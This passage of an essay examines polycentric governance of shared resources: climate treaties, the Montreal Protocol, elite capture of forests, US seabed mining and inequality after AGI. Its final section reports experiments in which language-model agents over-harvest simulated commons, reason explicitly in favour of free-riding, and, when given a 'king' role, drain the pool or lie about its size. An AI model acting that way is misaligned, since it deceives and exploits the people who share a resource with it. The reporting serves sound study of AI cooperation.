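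She discussed several objections herself. One was leakage, in which a rule in one place moves emissions elsewhere. European limits might send chemical production to countries without limits, and farmers who lose their land to a tree-planting project might clear a forest elsewhere. Protecting one forest can also raise the price of timber, which encourages loggers to cut more in other forests. Another was that inconsistent policies divide the market, so too few places may have rules under which a firm can sell a cleaner machine.

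Credits for cutting emissions created other problems. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, companies in rich countries could buy credits from projects in poorer ones. A review of 93 such projects found that the consultants who approved them usually lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Nearly 30 percent of the credits came from destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant. Because the factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, some seem to have produced the gas in order to destroy it.

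Ostrom too regarded free-riding as a major problem, but replied that reluctant actors would also try to free-ride on a treaty. This is a fair answer to free-riding but a weaker one to leakage, because a treaty that covers more countries leaves fewer places for emissions to move to.

### How the centres adjusted to each other

Ostrom's theory requires decision-making centres to adjust to one another, so a large number of climate projects is not enough. Polycentric theory usually also requires a few overarching rules that bind every centre and settle conflicts between them.

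Nearly every country joined the UN climate convention of 1992, which sets a common goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added the aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge, renews it every five years and reports on its progress. But a country that misses its pledge breaks no international law, and any country can leave after giving notice. Stricter rules apply only within particular territories. For example, a British law sets long-term targets and lets courts review whether the government is following it.

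The centres did adjust to each other, although states played a larger role than the phrase "bottom-up" suggests. After the Copenhagen climate conference failed to produce a new treaty in 2009, UN officials began recording and encouraging promises from cities and companies. National governments and international organisations started about a third of cross-border climate initiatives. Emissions trading, by contrast, spread from companies to governments. A couple of oil companies tried it internally, and over two decades it became one of the most popular government policies.

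Institutions have also adjusted to each other in less helpful ways. City networks compete for members, and funders duplicate each other's work and argue over who pays for what. About 40 percent of the partnerships between governments and private bodies launched at a UN summit in 2002 later became inactive.

Monitoring has been the biggest disappointment. Ostrom expected it to develop at every level, but most city networks have few or no provisions for it, and only a minority have set targets much more ambitious than those of national governments. Politicians have little incentive to fund a study that might show their policy failing. In Castellón, every farmer could tell from the guards' fines that most of the others were obeying the rules. Mayors in a city network often can't find out whether the other mayors have done anything, so they have much less information on which to base conditional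 cooperation.

### The record in late 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison between what countries have promised and what the Paris goals require. The edition of 21 October 2026, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains, concluded that the chance of staying within 1.5°C without a significant overshoot had gone. The lowest path still available peaks at around 1.7 to 1.8°C in the middle of the century, and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The cuts it requires are much larger than the ones countries have pledged:

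| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest available path | −18% | −45% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Pledged by countries, if they deliver in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |

Warming would reach about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges and continued with similar efforts. The year before, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C for the pledge scenario.

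According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of the official summary, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 others increased theirs by four times as much, 7.2 billion tonnes. Most of that increase probably came from ordinary economic growth in poorer countries rather than leakage, but it shows how little a group of willing countries can do alone. Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024.

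The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined three months later under a new president. Donald Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

Both times Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, other American centres of decision-making said they would continue to pursue its goals. After the first announcement, in 2017, about 900 businesses and 300 mayors declared that they still supported the agreement. Several states formed an alliance committed to the Paris goals, and by 2025 it had about two dozen governors, representing more than half of the American population. Some of these states have done a great deal. California, for example, cut its emissions to their 1990 level in 2016, four years before its deadline.

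American emissions still rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. This doesn't prove that the states' efforts failed, because emissions might have risen further without them.

The US federal government has taken powers away from states. In June 2025, for example, Trump signed measures revoking California's permission to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones. Ostrom's principle of a right to organise is supposed to prevent this, but no rule in the climate system protects that right. An overarching rule has to restrain the most powerful decision-making centre as well as the weakest if the others are to keep their independence.

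The gap between what countries promise and what their policies would deliver narrowed in 2026, but largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the US withdrawal, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

### What cheaper technology achieved

Projections of warming by 2100 have fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement, when they stood at 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP gives the agreement a good share of the credit. But solar panels became roughly 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and a power company that wants cheap electricity will buy them with or without the agreement. Solar and wind power have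 grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports that coal and oil have grown more slowly than forecasters expected.

A few studies have separated the two causes. Power stations in the north-eastern states with the permit auction cut their emissions sharply, but cheap natural gas was replacing coal there at the same time. The economists Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2015 that the region's emissions would have been about 24 percent higher without the programme, so it would account for roughly half of the reduction. Later work by Maniloff and Harrison Fell found some leakage, with gas-fired plants in nearby states generating more as coal plants inside the programme generated less. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the European market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008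 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU's total. These effects are real but modest. The European market also depends on a central body with power over its members, so it is better evidence for mixed systems than for voluntary ones.

Solar panels became cheap partly because of government policy. From 2000 onwards, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, which created a market that Chinese factories expanded to supply. No treaty required either country to do this, and neither was acting for the climate alone. Germany's spending made solar power cheaper for every other country, which may be the best example of what Ostrom hoped experiments would achieve.

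Cheap solar power reduced the temptation to burn coal, but technology could easily make irreversible acts more tempting. Better biotechnology makes a pathogen easier to build, and cheaper rockets and factories make it easier to launch a probe. Coal users could also switch to solar power, while an actor that wants another star system has no substitute for it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the layer. A few governments banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

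| | Paris Agreement | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets a country's limits? | The country itself | All members, in a common schedule |
| Does missing them break the treaty? | No | Yes |
| What happens to outsiders? | Nothing | Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with them |
| Who pays for poorer countries? | Rich countries, with no fixed share for each | Rich countries, in agreed shares, through a dedicated fund |

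The first version of the protocol required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later meetings tightened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and by 2010 for poorer ones. If all attempts at consensus fail, members can speed up the schedule for chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. They have not needed such a vote, but a government that holds out for special treatment knows that the others could outvote it. This partly solves the problem of unanimous consent, although a country must still agree to join, and adding a new chemical requires each country's approval.

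The trade rules gave countries a reason to join. A country outside the treaty could not trade CFCs with members, so its market shrank with every new member. The treaty took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Early members therefore didn't have to cut back alone, much like the Californian pumpers who signed a plan that needed 80 percent of them to sign. The fund, set up in 1990, removed the main objection of countries such as India and China, which had contributed little to the problem and did not want to pay for more expensive chemicals.

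Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. The main exception in the 1990s was Russia, which announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline. The other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its seven CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. Scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close around 2066.

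Ozone negotiators had an easier task than climate negotiators. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was working on substitutes it could sell at a higher price. In contrast, nearly every part of an economy depends on fossil fuels. Technology also contributed to the success on ozone, although companies had little reason to sell an expensive substitute until governments restricted the cheap original.

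The Montreal Protocol, sometimes taken as a victory for central authority, is closer to a polycentric system with unusually strong overarching rules. It has no police and no inspectors who can enter a factory without permission, and each government controls its own companies. The climate system mostly lacks such overarching rules, but individual centres can supply some of them. In 2026 the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and several other goods, which should reduce leakage and gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves.

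### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for blowing insulating foam. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no new production, so emissions should have kept falling as old foam and refrigerators leaked their remaining gas. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. The amount in the air was still falling, but half as fast as before. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again, most likely in eastern Asia.

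The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, contacted foam companies in China and reported in July 2018 that 18 of them had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from one South Korean island and one Japanese island to show that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The team could not trace the rest because large parts of the world had no instruments close enough.

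China's government had signed the treaty and did not want to defend a few cheap foam factories. It inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal equipment and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–2018 average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

This is a strong example of polycentric monitoring. Laboratories in several countries, a campaign group and journalists checked the same suspicion by different methods, and none needed China's permission to measure the air. The treaty gave them a clear rule to compare the evidence with. The Chinese state then enforced that rule, which no outside body could have done.

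Emissions took about seven years to rise and fall again. The extra emissions were only around 4 percent of peak annual emissions in the late 1980s, and they probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by no more than a few years. If each illegal factory could have destroyed the ozone layer in its first week, the scientists would have found the source too late to prevent the damage.

### Losing a member

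Climate policy can also survive large failures because the damage accumulates slowly. According to UNEP, five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. That is serious, and some of the harm will be permanent, but governments can still change course. The departure of the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, from the Paris Agreement worsened the projection in UNEP's 2025 report by a similar amount, and the other members had good reason to continue without it. A ban on releasing pathogens or launching probes might fail if even one such country left.

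Neither treaty has had to stop a great power from breaking a binding rule it badly wanted to break. The United States was free to leave the Paris Agreement, and China's government was willing to act against its own factories. If China's government had wanted the CFCs, the other members could have asked for explanations, withheld money from the fund and restricted trade in the chemicals. Like the American pressure on Taiwan, these penalties depend on the offender needing something from the others, and they take months or years to work.

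## Elite capture and unequal power

Elite capture occurs when the most powerful members of a shared institution turn its rules or benefits to their own advantage. They can sometimes write the rules, so they do not always have to break them to get their way. Capture is harder to notice than a violation because meetings still take place, guards still patrol, and records may show excellent compliance.

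### A forest in the Terai

Nepal's Forest Act of 1993 lets the government hand forests over to groups of local users. Each group writes a constitution, elects a committee, sets its own prices for wood and keeps the income. The scheme has a good reputation in the Middle Hills, where most households live close to a forest and use it mainly for firewood and fodder. In the Terai, the flat strip along the Indian border, the forests by contrast contain sal, a valuable hardwood, and lie mostly in the north. Migrants from the hills began settling in the north in the 1950s, but villagers farther south had already collected wood there for generations.

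When user groups formed in the Terai, people living beside the forest often decided who counted as a user and left out many of the southern villagers. Clear boundaries are the first of Ostrom's principles, but here they disadvantaged people with an older claim. Iversen, Chhetry and colleagues (2006), in *High value forests, hidden economies and elite capture*, argued that Nepal's policy drew on experience in the Middle Hills and overlooked how much conflict forming fair groups could cause in the Terai.

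Those who get into the group may not benefit equally either. Groups commonly sell timber to their members below the market price, which can favor households that can afford to buy it, even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose timber is worth 1,000 rupees per cubic foot and members pay 400. A household that buys 50 cubic feet for a new house gets a subsidy of 30,000 rupees. If ten of the group's hundred households build that year, the group gives up 300,000 rupees, or 3,000 per household. A landless family that can't afford timber even at 400 rupees loses its 3,000 and gets nothing in return.

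The people who set the price usually also keep the accounts and hire the guards, so other members have trouble finding out what the subsidy costs them. Andersson, Smith and colleagues (2018) point out in *Wealth and the distribution of benefits from tropical forests* that a village head may be the only link between residents and outside programmes. They report that neither residents nor civil society groups had seats on the local committees in Vietnam's national scheme of payments for forest protection.

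A rich member may profit from breaking the rules without needing any influence. If a truckload of illegal timber is worth $500, the fine is $50 and guards catch half of the trucks, the expected fine is $25 a load. Irrigators in Castellón faced similarly low fines and mostly obeyed, but they depended on their neighbours and expected them to obey too. A household that hires its own labour and sells its timber in town relies less on its neighbours and can treat the fine as a business expense.

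### How common capture is

Andersson and colleagues surveyed 3,929 households in 130 villages in Brazil, Cameroon, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and Vietnam. Forest income was more unequal where wealth was more unequal, and richer households took a disproportionate share of it. Some of that share is not capture in the ordinary sense, since a family with a chainsaw and a truck would cut more wood even under fair rules. More than 80 percent of the forest income came from state-owned forests, so the survey is weaker evidence about commons that villagers govern themselves.

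*Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes* (Persha and Andersson, 2014) provides more direct evidence. It compares harvests before and after governments gave local people more authority over forests, using data on 56 forests and 174 community groups in four countries. Local groups made more of their own rules afterwards, but the risk that elites would take the benefits was significantly higher and grew over time. The increase was much smaller where an outside organisation had helped set up the local institution.

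Outside organisations may prefer to work in villages that are already fairly well run, which would make them look more effective than they are. Cook, Wright and Andersson (2017), in *Local Politics of Forest Governance*, studied 200 municipalities in Bolivia and Guatemala and argued that support from non-governmental organisations can also make local governments less responsive to residents.

The economist Jean-Philippe Platteau explained why aid organisations often strengthen the local elites they meant to bypass. An organisation needs someone in the village who speaks its language, writes proposals and signs for the money, which gives that intermediary a great deal of bargaining power. Suppose a project brings $100 per household, but only if the leader acting as intermediary cooperates. Villagers who would otherwise get nothing may accept $20 and let the leader keep $80. If they could get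 $30 without him, he would have to offer them at least that much.

Platteau described one African village association whose foreign sponsor discovered that the leader was misusing its funds. The members stood by him, saying that everyone had gained from the project and that it was natural for a leader to gain more. Their view was reasonable from their position, but it means that a vote by the members may not reveal capture, let alone end it.

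His remedy was for donors to pay in instalments, check the accounts, and stop if they found fraud. This works only if the leader has no other donor to turn to. When many donors compete for local partners, a leader who loses one donor can find another, and a donor in a hurry will ask few questions. This is a problem for polycentric governance, because having many centres weakens discipline unless they tell each other which leaders they have caught.

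Elite capture is not always permanent. *Revisiting the issue of elite capture in participatory initiatives*, by Lund and Saito-Jensen, follows two communities, in Tanzania and India, where elites took control of forestry projects early on and disadvantaged groups later got around that control through various forms of resistance. Those groups had time to organise, and the forest still existed when they succeeded.

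### Unequal players facing a disaster

Inequality can also keep a group from cooperating in the first place. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, using Milinski and colleagues' game, in which six players try to raise €120 over ten rounds. In this version, if the group failed, players had a 50 percent risk of losing their remaining money.

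Everyone started with €40, but a computer made their contributions in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it took €2 per round from each player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40. If all six then gave €2 in each remaining round, the group would reach its target, leaving each rich player with €26 and each poor player with €14. If everybody stopped contributing, the rich would keep €20 on average and the poor €14, so the poor gained nothing from an equal split. If the rich gave €20 each and the poor €8, all six would finish with €20.

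Some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they intended to give. Nothing bound them to it. These are the numbers of groups that reached the target:

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Unequal groups that succeeded almost eliminated the difference in wealth between their rich and poor players, and their rich players contributed more from the start. In the first round that players controlled, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. When asked afterwards whether the rich should have contributed more, 90 percent of poor players agreed, compared with only 62 percent of rich players.

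This evidence is weak because there were only ten groups in each condition. Even if inequality made no difference, the unequal groups would do at least this much worse than the equal ones (two successes against five) about one time in six. However, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) supports the result with a much larger experiment, which tested more than 1,600 people in groups of two and four. When a group had to reach a threshold, unequal endowments made it less likely to succeed. Rich players may think it fair for everyone to give the same amount, while poor players think everyone should give the same percentage, and this disagreement can cause the group to miss the threshold.

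Other kinds of inequality can help. In the same study's games without a threshold, groups gained most when the richer players' contributions also did the most good. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) found in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* that groups whose members stood to lose different amounts in a disaster avoided it more often than equal groups did. Perhaps players with a lot to lose are willing to contribute more than their share. Post-AGI actors could easily have the harmful combination if the best-equipped ones could also shelter from the consequences.

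### Power in polycentric theory

*The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) criticises researchers for mapping who is connected to whom while mostly leaving out who gets their way. Two systems can have the same number of centres on paper, even if a few centres make all the important decisions in one of them. Having many centres can even hide this imbalance, because outsiders find it hard to see where a decision was really made.

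Morrison and colleagues distinguish three types of power. Power by design is the formal authority to make laws, collect taxes and hand out money. Pragmatic power belongs to the people who apply the rules from day to day and can quietly fail to do so. Framing power is the ability to shape what people think the problem is. All three affect Australia's Great Barrier Reef. National law, an agreement with the state of Queensland and the reef's World Heritage status protect it. According to them, officials sympathetic to industry have used their discretion to avoid applying some of the rules. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media have presented regulation as an obstacle to economic development, which built public support for repealing related laws.

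An index of sanctions or nested institutions would miss most of this. The reef has good formal rules, and a researcher might reasonably code it as meeting nearly all of Ostrom's principles. But Morrison and colleagues offer a research agenda with three illustrations, and do not measure whether the same problems are less severe in central systems. A single ministry also has officials who ignore violations. Morrison and colleagues accept that all governance involves unequal power, and that a powerful actor can sometimes use it to bring the others together.

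Ostrom argued that larger units can restrain local tyrants, and the forest studies give this some support. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a dissertation that combined case studies with a larger dataset, concluded that capture declined when the state or outsiders deliberately favoured the poor, or when independent people kept challenging the elite's authority. *Decentralization and Deforestation* found that in Peru and Bolivia, ties between local governments and other bodies did more for forests where government was decentralised. It also found that these ties were no more common under decentralised government, so decentralisation does not create them.

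All these checks rely on someone stronger than the local elite or independent of it. The largest unit has nobody above it, but its own courts and voters might restrain it, or the smaller units might combine against it. The deep seabed is a recent test of both.

### Seabed nodules

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor. They contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, and grow by a few millimetres in a million years. An estimated 21 billion tonnes are spread over 4.5 million square kilometres in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). Animals live on the nodules and in the mud around them. Scientists who revisited the site of a small 1979 mining test more than forty years later could still see the tracks.

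The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, decides who may explore or mine it. A company needs a member state to sponsor it, and the Authority reserves some areas for developing countries and must share its revenue from mining. The Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, but as of January 2026 it had not finished its rules for mining (Perkins Coie, *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point*, 2026).

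The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had explored under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. In 2021 Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to complete its rules. The Authority missed the deadline. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining under a 1980 US law, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days.

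The United States never joined the convention, so it did not strictly leave the shared forum, but it had treated the convention as a statement of customary law for decades. Its decision let companies choose between an authority that needs the agreement of many governments and a single agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose government wants the metals.

NOAA moved quickly, merging the separate reviews for exploration and mining into one in January 2026. The Metals Company then filed a new application covering about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000, and NOAA found that it met all the legal requirements (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). By June another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had passed an early stage of the process (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S.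 Seabed Mining Move*). On 9 November the Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*). It did not yet have American permission to begin commercial extraction.

Other governments, including China, have objected, and about forty want a moratorium or a pause on seabed mining. The Authority began investigating whether its contractors had broken their obligations, but NOAA went ahead anyway. The Authority can withhold or cancel its own contracts, but that matters little to a company with permission from elsewhere. Other countries might still refuse to recognise the company's right to the metal, and lawyers and other experts told S&P Global that companies using the American route could face expensive litigation. The Iowa claim clubs had a similar weakness,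 since they could not issue titles of their own.

The challenge most likely to delay a permit came from inside the United States. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying the company's exploration application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The groups argue that the agency failed to publish documents that the public had a right to review. If they win, NOAA may have to repeat part of the process, but an American court applying the 1980 law cannot make the company go back to the Authority.

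The American position has some merit. The Authority had existed for three decades without finishing its mining rules, and members of a forum that never reaches a decision have reason to look elsewhere. The Metals Company also maintains that collecting nodules is a less damaging way to get metal than mining on land. A body that asked everyone to wait through a long reflection would face the same impatience for much longer.

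The other members of the Authority could monitor every step of the company's plans but had no means of stopping them. The company announced the plans, NOAA published notices and held hearings, and opponents had more than eighteen months to respond. The application covers only about 1.4 percent of the zone, so a mistake there would leave most of the nodules in place, but several more applications are pending.

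### If the gap were much wider

The households of Törbel differed in how many cows they owned, but each needed the others to maintain the alp. Suppose instead that, after AGI, one actor had far better AI systems than the rest, and the others relied on those systems to run their hospitals, factories and defences. Platteau's bargaining problem would then apply to whole countries. A state that would collapse without its supplier would accept almost any terms, including rules that did not bind the supplier.

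The leader would also have less reason to cooperate. *Social dilemmas among unequals* derives a condition for cooperation in repeated games where the main penalty for defecting is that the others stop contributing. Each player must expect to gain more from the others' future contributions than it saves by keeping its own. Suppose a group has 100 units in total, each unit contributed returns half a unit to every member, and there is a 90 percent chance of another round. A member with 25 units saves 12.5 by keeping them and risks losing 33.75 (90 percent of half of the other 75), so it should cooperate. A member with 60 units saves 30 and risks losing only 18, so it does better by keeping them.

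This result applies to voluntary cooperation in a simple game, and the paper also shows that some inequality can be necessary when members differ in productivity. Still, it makes precise the worry that a dominant actor might need too little from anyone else. Such an actor might protect the shared resource anyway if it expected most of the benefit, but the others would then depend on its interests rather than on the institution.

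The leading actors would probably also write the rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which covered the five countries that had already tested one. Most other states still joined, because a world with fewer nuclear powers was safer for them too. An agreement on self-replicating probes could ban new launches but leave existing fleets in place. Weaker actors might be right to sign it, but part of the long reflection's outcome would be settled before it began.

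Weaker states such as Nauru would have little leverage to ask for more. When the United States chose to pursue seabed mining outside the International Seabed Authority, it kept its markets, its navy and its allies. If Nauru left the Authority, little would change except that it would lose its vote. Morrison and colleagues suggest that more centralised forms of polycentric governance may suit problems where power is very unequal and people disagree about the solution. That could protect weaker states if the central body were accountable to them, but the strongest actor would be the most likely to control it.

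Weak actors would keep some bargaining power if they too could commit an irreversible act. Great powers have to listen to a small state that can build a dangerous pathogen. Any workable order would require that state to give up this ability, and the state would want to know how much influence its vote would carry afterwards. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

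## How AI agents manage shared resources in experiments

After AGI, some of those sharing a resource may be AI systems, or people who leave the daily decisions to them. Researchers have started to study this by letting AI agents manage a simulated commons. Each agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A program describes the situation to the model in words and carries out the action given in its reply.

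### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced the best-known of these simulations, GovSim. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each round stands for a month:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces who took what.
3. The agents discuss the result in ordinary language. They can agree on limits, but nothing binds them.
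4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

A full lake can supply 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. A run succeeds if the fishery lasts twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a pasture and for factory owners who pollute a river.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each one five times on each version of the experiment. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Most of the others wiped out the resource within a month or two. Poor foresight seems to explain much of this failure. When the researchers asked models in isolation how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 percent of the time. The models that chose sustainable amounts more often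 also kept the resource going longer.

Without discussion, the four best models overused the resource by 22 percent more. In most conversations the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable level, which fits Ostrom's point that real users, unlike Hardin's herders, can talk to each other.

Piatti and colleagues also told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, which added four months to the average survival time. They took the idea from moral philosophy, where people test an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the hint also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the hint out of its own GovSim runs because it supplies reasoning that the agents ought to produce themselves.

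Cooperation was also fragile. In one test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle down before a fifth joined with instructions to pursue only its own profit. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent.

### Whether newer models do better

Some newer models do much better when the agents are equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested eleven models in SovSim, a simulation in which four agents draw on a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. GPT-5 and o3 preserved the pool for all twelve rounds in every run, although the agents could not talk to each other.

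Part of this improvement comes from SovSim being an easier game, because GPT-4o also had a perfect record in it. SovSim limits each of these equal agents to $30 a round and pays everyone a share of whatever is left in the pool, while GovSim pays only for the catch. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified GovSim fishery. Failures were less common than in 2024, but even with plenty of fish, only 52.5 percent of groups got through twelve rounds without anyone starving.

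Better reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game for fifteen rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and could contribute some to a common project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. Copies could also join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other.

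Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. o1-mini, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, averaged 5.4. It gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time, and its explanations often explicitly described free-riding as the most profitable choice. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, never gave that little at its medium setting, so reasoning alone can't be the cause of the low contributions.

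Every model also enforced cooperation more often with rewards than with punishments, while people in the earlier experiment did the reverse. Rewards can keep a group contributing to a project, but they are a poor defence against an actor that expects to gain everything from one forbidden act.

The contrast between reasoning models and others had faded by 2026 in at least one set of tests, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where six recent models all defected in games played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when the other players varied. The most effective remedies were contracts, in which players agreed to pay each other depending on what they did, and a mediator that acted for any player who delegated the decision. A computer program carried out these agreements automatically in the experiment, but great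 powers would have no such program above them.

These results depend heavily on the model and the instructions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69 to 71.5 percent for four of Anthropic's leading models and 1.5 to 6.3 percent for OpenAI's two newest small models. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents selfish goals, which may be why they found no such gap between models.

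### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm also let the agents make rules, which brings his experiment closer to the villages Ostrom studied. After each harvest, they could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that set catch limits, imposed fines, moved savings between members or expelled someone. A checker tested each law on a copy of the fishery and showed its predicted effects before the agents voted.

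With plenty of fish, lawmaking raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent. With only 40 runs in each condition, this could still be chance once one allows for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five, lawmaking barely helped:

| Arrangement in the shrinking lake | Runs survived without starvation |
|---|---|
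| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% |
| One agent enacts laws alone | 15% |

The result under dictators was not significantly better than under majority rule. It is also weak evidence about central authority, because the dictators passed fewer laws than the voters did.

Agents often proposed expelling members to save the rest, then voted the proposals down. To find out why, Rehm took one such law and changed how the ballot presented it. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the member, and 55 percent when the removal was delayed and the preview showed no one being removed. Most agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not simply overlooked it. In a similar test with severe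 scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91 percent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5 percent of the time after reading one about self-interest.

Whoever writes the ballot or the instructions for such agents therefore has a lot of power over the outcome, perhaps more than any voter. The result is also worrying for decisions that would gradually hand authority to AI systems, because those decisions also have delayed effects and no named victim.

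### One agent with more power

SovSim comes closer to the problem of unequal post-AGI actors. Borah adapted it from an experiment with human players by Cox, Elinor Ostrom and Walker. In one version, a "boss" moves after the other three agents and can see what they took. In another, a "king" also moves last but may take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king alone knows the size of the pool and can lie about it. These are the numbers of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted twelve rounds:

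| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Long-term self-interest cannot explain these collapses. An agent earns a third of every dollar it takes and a quarter of every dollar left in the pool. Suppose the pool is full and the three peasants take $15 each. If the king takes the remaining $75, it earns $25 and the game ends, but if it takes only $15, it earns $20 and the pool refills. Over twelve such rounds, the king earns $240.

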